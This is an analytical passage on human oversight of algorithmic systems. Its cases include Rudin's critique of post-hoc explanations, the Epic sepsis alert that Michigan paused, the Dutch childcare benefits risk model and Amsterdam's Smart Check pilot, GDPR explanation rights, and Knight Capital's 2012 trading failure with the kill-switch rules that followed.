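Developers can also keep a complex model and compute an explanation for each prediction afterwards. Two popular methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output, and divides it among the inputs using a game theory formula for sharing a joint payoff. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when its value is revealed, across every possible order of revealing the values.

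Either method might have shown that asthma lowered a patient's score in the pneumonia network. But editing the explanation would not have repaired the network, because the network does not use the explanation to calculate anything. The additive model calculates its scores from the same curves that researchers see on the screen, so editing a curve changes the scores.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not rely on such explanations for high-stakes decisions. An explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches nine times out of ten, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions can get the reasons for them wrong. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to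 the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Race helped to predict the scores, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS may depend on race only through them.

Explanations of image classifiers often leave out even more. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most affected the output, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. In an example from Rudin, the maps for a picture of a dog look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

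Rudin would use interpretable models instead, and argues that this does not usually reduce accuracy. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a defendant. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). In Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results improved performance much more, because it helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

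Rudin suggests a legal ban on using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The argument about faithfulness is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can answer a narrow question correctly without reproducing the whole model. For instance, SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction, although they do not show how the model would treat a slightly different patient. Rudin also accepts that explanations can reveal faults. Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine, and Rudin thinks even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed this.

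An explanation that reveals a fault is therefore useful, but one that looks normal is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, and it could do harm if it makes doctors less watchful. People already tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is known as automation bias. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) cites a program for reading mammograms that made radiologists worse at detecting disease because they relied on it too heavily.

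People often reply to Rudin that some tasks need complex models. Most of Rudin's examples involve tables of meaningful facts, such as a criminal record, that a short list of rules can use. A pixel of an X-ray means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be useless, and the largest language models are even harder to interpret. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Rudin also concedes that some high-stakes tasks may require a complete black box, but reports no such case in years of work on medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance.

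The pneumonia results suggest that how much accuracy researchers lose by choosing an interpretable model depends partly on how good interpretable methods are at the time. In the 1990s, they had to give up some accuracy to get a readable model. By 2015, they could recover nearly all of that accuracy on the same patients, using a model whose every term can be plotted on a graph.

### The alert that Michigan switched off

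Epic Systems sells software for electronic medical records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. The first version was a logistic regression, the simple type of model the pneumonia researchers had chosen. But it was proprietary, and Rudin counts a secret formula as a black box even if it is simple.

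In 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that they were getting too many sepsis alerts. The hospital paused the alerts for this reason three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The hospital's clinical AI governing committee made the decision, and its chair co-wrote the letter by Finlayson and colleagues. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

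Wong and colleagues found the same thing when they counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the reason is that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the number of patients fell by 35% and those who remained were sicker on average. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%.

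Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious. Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the extra alerts were accurate, and they note that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff and beds. The pause was reasonable whether or not the alerts were accurate, because many hospitals' procedures for responding to them assume bacterial sepsis and may not suit patients with COVID-19.

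The patients had changed while the model stayed locked, which makes this a case of distribution shift. A patient with the same record would have had the same score in January as in April. OpenAI could restore an older ChatGPT because the fault lay in the new version, but an older sepsis model would have been used on the same COVID-19 patients. Retraining would have required records of many such patients with known outcomes, and few existed in April 2020. The hospital could switch the alerts off at once. If Epic had published the formula, staff might have seen how many points the model gave for a fever and expected a surge of alerts in an epidemic that causes fevers.

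### How much the alert had been worth

The pandemic explains the surge in alerts, but the model had performed poorly before it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported.

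With an alert threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), so its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the study, so staff had to respond to about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

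Epic objected that the threshold was low and would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the cases the model missed at a threshold of 6. The disagreement over the definition of sepsis is more serious. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

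Some of the sepsis model's apparent skill came from the doctors' own judgment. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually prescribe because they already suspect an infection, so the treatment data showed which patients the doctors were worried about. The pneumonia models had a related problem, because good treatment made asthmatics look safe.

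An alert that comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis will often be too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

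These results also help to show what Michigan gave up when it switched off the alerts. Neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study mentions a substitute, so nurses and doctors presumably had to spot sepsis on their own. They had already been doing most of that work in the 2018–2019 records, where only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) had been flagged by the model but not given antibiotics in time by staff. Overstretched staff may have missed more cases during the pandemic, but they probably still caught enough to make the pause fairly safe.

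### A new version, and the old one still in use

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan's. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

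False alarms are still common. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan they made up 30% of all cases, so the alert would have caught only about 42% of the total.

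The model's measured performance also depends on how its scores are evaluated. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays. When they judged the second version by each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86. When they judged every score separately, it fell to 0.62. A nurse who receives an alert has to act on the current score without knowing whether it will be the patient's highest.

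The second version is harder to read than the first and more accurate, but this is weaker evidence against Rudin than it seems. Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of the first version's design and added the local tuning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from complexity. Rudin's milder proposal would help to settle this, because Epic would have to report how well a readable model does on the same data.

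Michigan's suspension ended before November 2024. Wong, Currey and colleagues mention that all four health systems used the first version for live alerts until the second replaced it, but they do not say when Michigan turned it back on or what evidence justified doing so. They could not test both versions silently, with no alerts reaching the staff, because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care, although Michigan had managed without the alerts in the spring of 2020.

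### Deciding in advance how a medical model may change

A manufacturer that wants to update an approved medical device may have to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again, which is slow if a model needs frequent retraining. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in their original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. On 29 December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*.

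The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

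Under such a plan, the maker of a sepsis model might propose to retrain it every three months on each hospital's recent patients. The maker could promise to release a retrained version only if it catches at least 60% of cases in a separate test set and at least 20% of its alerts are right. If a retrained version failed, the hospital would keep the current one. Extending the model to children would fall outside this plan and probably require a new application.

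A change control plan partly repairs Wang's analogy between algorithms and licensed medicines, because regulators examine the limits and tests for future versions as well as the version on sale. But the limits are only as good as the tests, and sepsis alerts affect the data used in those tests. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and researchers use those same orders to decide which patients had a suspected infection. A false alarm could therefore be counted as a correct prediction and used to train the next version. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for signs of this feedback loop and found that sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates after the second version was introduced, which is reassuring but does not rule out the loop.

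The FDA issued the current version of its guidance in August 2025. It is final but not binding, so manufacturers may propose other approaches that satisfy the law. The guidance also explains which changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In August 2026 an international forum of medical device regulators finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). That month the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

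None of this would have applied to Epic's original alert. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the tool did not need FDA review before hospitals used it, and that no formal system monitored its safety across sites. Even with a plan, the FDA would have reviewed changes to the model, but the trouble in April 2020 came from a model that had not changed. A plan could have let Epic release a retrained version sooner, once enough data existed. Until then, the hospital would still have needed nurses who reported the problem and a committee with the power to switch the alerts off.

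## Two Dutch welfare models: one opaque, one interpretable

For more than six years, the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out childcare benefit applications for officials to check. Parents waiting for the benefit did not know that the model had picked out their application, and the officials who checked it did not know why. Michigan's nurses, by contrast, could tell that the sepsis alert was malfunctioning and knew whom to tell. Amsterdam later built a readable model for welfare applications, tested it for bias, tried it on real applicants for a few months, and abandoned it.

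### What the tax authority's model scored

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch state reimburses between a third and 96% of a family's childcare costs, with the poorest families getting the most. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount later, so families that received too much must pay back the excess. In 2013, staff built the risk classification model to catch mistakes before the money went out. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, the model scored pending applications for childcare and rent benefits every month from April 2013 to November 2019. A score near 1 meant the application probably contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials checked by hand as many of the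 highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest description of the model. The model was trained on past applications that officials had found correct or incorrect. This produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, including the distance between home and nursery and whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. On the scorecard for May 2018, one answer to the citizenship question added eight points and the other subtracted one. The director of the benefits department said that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk score but could not produce a high score by itself. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch.

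The letter to parliament gives two reasons for including citizenship. A criminal gang had recently registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect benefits in their names, and staff had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Foreigners can receive the benefit if they live in the country legally, but the model had no indicator for that. The data protection authority concluded that using citizenship was discriminatory, and that it was unnecessary because a less intrusive method was available.

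By then the indicator was no longer in use. Staff had dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors in applications, and it disappeared from the rent model after April 2019. A later analysis found that another indicator, based on age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The number may have been a proxy for immigrant background, since immigrants receive theirs later in life than people born in the Netherlands.

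### How opaque it was, and how it learned

Amnesty calls the model a black box because the officials who used it could not see how it reached a score. They could not see the score either. But the scorecard was a table of points that the department's data specialists could read. Like Epic's first sepsis model, it was opaque because its owner kept it secret, not because its mathematics was hard to understand.

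An official who knows that an application scored 0.95 may keep looking until they find a problem, which is a reason to hide the score from them. But if they also don't know what looked suspicious, they can't tell the parent which fact to clear up. In September 2021 the benefits department began a small trial of a different method on 500 rent applications. It uses fixed warning signs, such as three rent changes in quick succession, and the official and the applicant both learn which sign led to the check.

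Amnesty also describes the model as a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked "independently and autonomously", which makes the process sound more automatic than it was. Staff chose most of the indicators in 2013 and later supplied thousands of new examples, and training on these produced new weights. The model then scored each month's applications with a fixed scorecard. The eight scorecards that the data protection authority obtained are between three and nine months apart, so the model was effectively a series of locked models.

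The model still had a feedback loop, because the new examples included applications that earlier versions had selected. Staff also checked some applications at random, which is the kind of exploration the lender in the opening example needed. But random checks help only if the verdicts are right. Officials sometimes cut a benefit because a parent had not sent in a document, or because the department had failed to record one properly. If those cases entered the training data as incorrect applications, the model would have learned to find people who have trouble with paperwork. Random checks would not have corrected this, because officials judged those files under the same rules.

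### What the model did, and what the rules did

Tens of thousands of parents suffered in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and some lost their homes. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Amnesty is careful not to blame the algorithm for all of this. The model selected which applications an official would examine, but it did not determine who was entitled to a benefit. For new applicants, the examination delayed the first payment, sometimes by months. People who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount while officials considered the change they had asked for.

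The worst damage came from the rules that applied once an official found something. A missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough for the authority to reclaim everything a family had received. If the authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. Separate fraud teams also searched by nationality without using the model. In one case, after a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

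A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), tried to separate these effects. The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. The researchers compared 1,200 of these applications with 1,200 that officials had checked for other reasons, and found no sign that people selected by the model got harsher treatment. Officials had telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as the nursery, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. When childcare applicants had not fully answered a request for documents, officials sent a reminder to 32% of those the model had selected and 7% of the comparison group.

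This clears the model of less than it seems to. The study's comparison groups were themselves people whom the department considered high-risk, and the rent group turned out to be unsuitable. The study also did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone. An applicant with a low score normally got the money without such a check, so a high score mainly exposed a family to rules that could turn a small mistake into a large debt. Because the model gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship, it exposed them more often. Of the roughly 80,000 people it selected, about 5,500 later received official recognition as victims of the scandal, so most victims must have got into trouble some other way.

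### Why nobody halted it sooner

The deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator in 2013, the year the model came into use. After the department explained it, the deputy replied that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Checking this would have required looking at who the model selected. Staff did evaluate its technical performance, the handling of cases and the money it brought in, but by the ministry's own account they did not reflect enough on its output as a whole until the end of 2019. When an advisory committee asked about the model at that time, staff described the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among them.

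The department also had a financial reason not to look. Amnesty reports that the tax authority had to show that its new anti-fraud methods recovered enough money to cover their costs.

Outsiders could not check for themselves. The data protection authority received a tip about nationality in April 2017. That July the tax authority told it in writing that nationality was not a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department admitted that the tax authority's statements had been incorrect or incomplete. According to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, the chair of the data protection authority later complained that the tax authority had misled it several times. The national ombudsman opened an inquiry into the risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December.

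The department stopped using the model in November 2019 because of a staff shortage. Objections and complaints had built up, and the officials who had been checking the model's selections were moved to deal with them. Managers made the stop permanent in July 2020 because the assessment required by data protection law did not properly describe the model's privacy risks. They approved that assessment in March 2021.

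### A court stops a system it could not inspect

Meanwhile, a court had stopped one such system more quickly. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records from tax, benefits, housing and other public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Several civil society groups and a trade union federation sued the Dutch state over it, and the District Court of The Hague ruled on 5 February 2020.

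The state had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to them. The claimants said SyRI could use self-learning methods, the state denied it, and the judges could not tell who was right. SyRI had operated only in neighbourhoods the authorities considered problem areas, and the judges also could not check whether the state had done enough to prevent discrimination. People were not automatically told that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not easily defend themselves.

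The court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but held that the SyRI legislation was too opaque and too hard to verify to strike a fair balance with that right. It declared the legislation not binding, which removed SyRI's legal basis nationwide. The state did not appeal. The ruling did not ban other risk models, and it did not concern the tax authority's.

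The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, which they could hardly have done without seeing the model. The state's failure to make the system checkable was reason enough for the court to stop it, so secrecy counted against the state. In the childcare case, the data protection authority spent three years establishing facts about the model that the tax authority already knew.

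### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating this. In June 2025 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published the story of Smart Check, the city's model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details. The city handed over its documents and code immediately, whereas the reporters had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

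Investigators in Amsterdam can ask welfare applicants for their bank statements and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable sum of curves like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. According to the city's entry for Smart Check in the national algorithm register, it is clear which data led to a flag. The model used 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality, ethnic background and other legally protected characteristics, though the designers knew that other facts could stand in for them.

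Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Figures for the original model show how hard it is even to say what bias means:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
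| Share wrongly flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship. On the fourth it disadvantaged the Dutch, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. These results conflict even though the calculations were correct. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When the rates differ like this, making an imperfect model fairer on one measure generally makes it less fair on another. The rates are also doubtful because they depend on human verdicts that the city admitted were partly subjective.

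The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' own decisions were also biased, but in a different way. Caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

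### Reweighting, and the live trial

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found 60 out of 100 non-Western applicants worth investigating, and 40 out of 100 Western ones. One could multiply each of the 60 by 50/60 and each of the 40 by 50/40, so that both groups contribute 50 positive cases, and adjust the negative cases in the opposite direction. The training data then contain no overall link between nationality and suspicion for the model to pick up through other facts. The city moved its weights in the same directions as in this example. Afterwards the shares of wrong flags for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The city did not correct for anything else, and the model became more unfair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

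The city then used Smart Check on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August 2023, while the register gives April to July. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. Smart Check was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city also investigated more applications than before, and the investigations were hardly any more likely to uncover a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

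A plausible explanation for the excess investigations is that the model's cut-off suited its training data, in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. That cut-off would be much too low for people on benefits in general, of whom caseworkers had been flagging about 7%, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is more puzzling, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to have explained it. Three months of applications may have been too few to rule out chance. The city also replaced the caseworkers' screening completely, so it had nothing to compare the model with. It could have randomly assigned half the applications to the model and the rest to caseworkers.

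Even if the new bias was partly due to chance, the decision to stop was sound, because the model had failed at its main purpose of sparing people investigations. Raising the cut-off would have meant another experiment on welfare applicants, with no strong reason to expect that the bias would not return.

### How much interpretability helped

Amsterdam could explain each flag, unlike the tax authority's officials. A caseworker could see which facts had raised an applicant's score and check whether they were correct. The city could also show outsiders exactly how the model worked.

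But the curves could not have shown the bias against people with a non-Western nationality, because nationality was not one of the 15 inputs. The city found the bias by comparing the model's flags with investigators' verdicts separately for each group, which it could also have done with a black box. Even with all the code and every weight available, neither city staff nor reporters could predict the reversal in the pilot. The curves show how a model will score a given applicant, but the number of wrong flags also depends on who applies and what investigators find.

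The tax authority's scorecard supports the same conclusion. It listed citizenship and the points assigned to it. People inside the department could have read it at any time, but nobody with the power to stop the model looked at it and objected.

Advance testing and the trial's limited length did more for Amsterdam. Before the pilot, the city had written down what the model was supposed to achieve, so it could recognise failure. A pilot also ends by default, whereas stopping the tax authority's model required a decision that for years nobody had both the evidence and the authority to make. Amsterdam's decision to stop still left a problem, because applications went back to caseworkers whose screening had its own bias against women, which the city had accepted for years without a pilot.

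### The objection that no test could answer

The Participatieraad, a council that represents people on benefits, advised the city on Smart Check. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as valuable input, which understates its opposition. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025), Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, says that the council distrusted the plan from the start and that everyone opposed it. Its members knew what earlier fraud systems had done to people like them. They doubted that a better model was the right answer when the city could have put the effort into helping applicants instead of screening them for possible fraud.

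The project's defenders replied that investigations were happening anyway. According to the register entry, investigations can be unpleasant, and the city hoped the algorithm would help reduce them and prevent people from getting into trouble, while keeping benefits affordable. If caseworkers must choose whom to investigate, it is kinder to use a model that makes fewer mistakes, and its mistakes are easier to measure.

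This is a good reply to someone who objects to computers, but the council objected partly to suspicion itself. People are still wrongly investigated even if the errors are evenly distributed. Amnesty International (2026) has since published legal and scientific arguments for contesting governments' use of risk profiling. The pilot weakened the defenders' case by their own standards, since more people faced investigation than before. The disagreement would have remained even if the pilot had succeeded, because it concerns how a city should treat people who ask for help.

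### What one applicant can demand

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws that contain suitable safeguards. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

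An official made the final decision about the benefit in both Dutch welfare cases, so a government could argue that the decision was not based "solely" on automated processing and that Article 22 did not apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union weakened this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself count as the automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. This ruling does not fit the childcare model neatly, because officials did not see the score. But nobody reviewed the selection before it delayed a family's money, and a delay of several months is arguably a significant enough effect for Article 22. The court in The Hague left open whether SyRI's risk reports fell under the article.

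Where Article 22 does apply, another part of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides what the customer may see.

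Such an explanation would have exposed a serious fault in the childcare model. An applicant without Dutch citizenship could have learned that a Dutch passport would have lowered their total on the May 2018 scorecard by nine points. This kind of explanation works well when a model uses a fact it should not use at all, but it would not have revealed what went wrong in Amsterdam's pilot. A woman wrongly flagged by Smart Check could have received a full and accurate account of all 15 facts without learning that Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often than men.

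Even a successful challenge usually corrects one decision and leaves the system running. Officials pay the benefit they had withheld, and the next month the model scores everyone else with the same weights. Applicants whom the childcare model had selected filed about 3,700 objections and 334 appeals, each about the applicant's own benefit. Stopping the system requires the power to rule on the processing as a whole. Data protection authorities have that power because the GDPR allows them to ban processing, and the court in The Hague used a similar power against SyRI. The objections did help to end the childcare model, but only because there were so many that the department needed its staff to answer them.

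## Automated trading and the duty to have a kill function

In August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital traded on the stock market for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The program followed rules that programmers had written by hand and was not a learning system. The case shows how much money a firm can lose when it has no way to stop a system that acts more than a thousand times a second. Since January 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", a means of cancelling their orders immediately.

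### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent orders") and sent one or more smaller "child orders" to the exchanges to fill each one.

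The router had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, if someone had switched Power Peg on, it would have kept trading after the parent order was full.

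In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

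On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but this information never reached the router.

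Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

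By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, built up at an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit of $2 million would have stopped the router within a second. A limit that tight might also have interrupted normal business, because the account held positions from several sources. But a limit of $200 million would still have stopped the router in under a minute and a half.

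Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the servers began to malfunction too. This was in effect a rollback, and it failed because the engineers restored the old code while incoming orders still used the flag in its new sense.

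The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted service to customers, but the engineers could then have looked for the fault without Knight losing about $10 million a minute. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when losses reached a limit, but it had never considered that the router might need one. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it responded by fixing that desk's system.

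### From order limits to a kill function

Knight had broken a rule that was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset financial limit. It must also block orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot loosen them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. In the SEC's first enforcement of the rule, Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings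 (SEC, 2013).

The American rule is mainly about keeping bad orders out of the market, while EU law also requires firms to be able to cancel orders already sent. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the details, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Under Article 12 of the regulation, a firm must be able to immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on any or all of the exchanges and other trading venues it uses.

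A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. It can then cancel the orders of one faulty program and leave the rest. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that firms may combine switches and procedures instead of connecting a single button to every system, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset.

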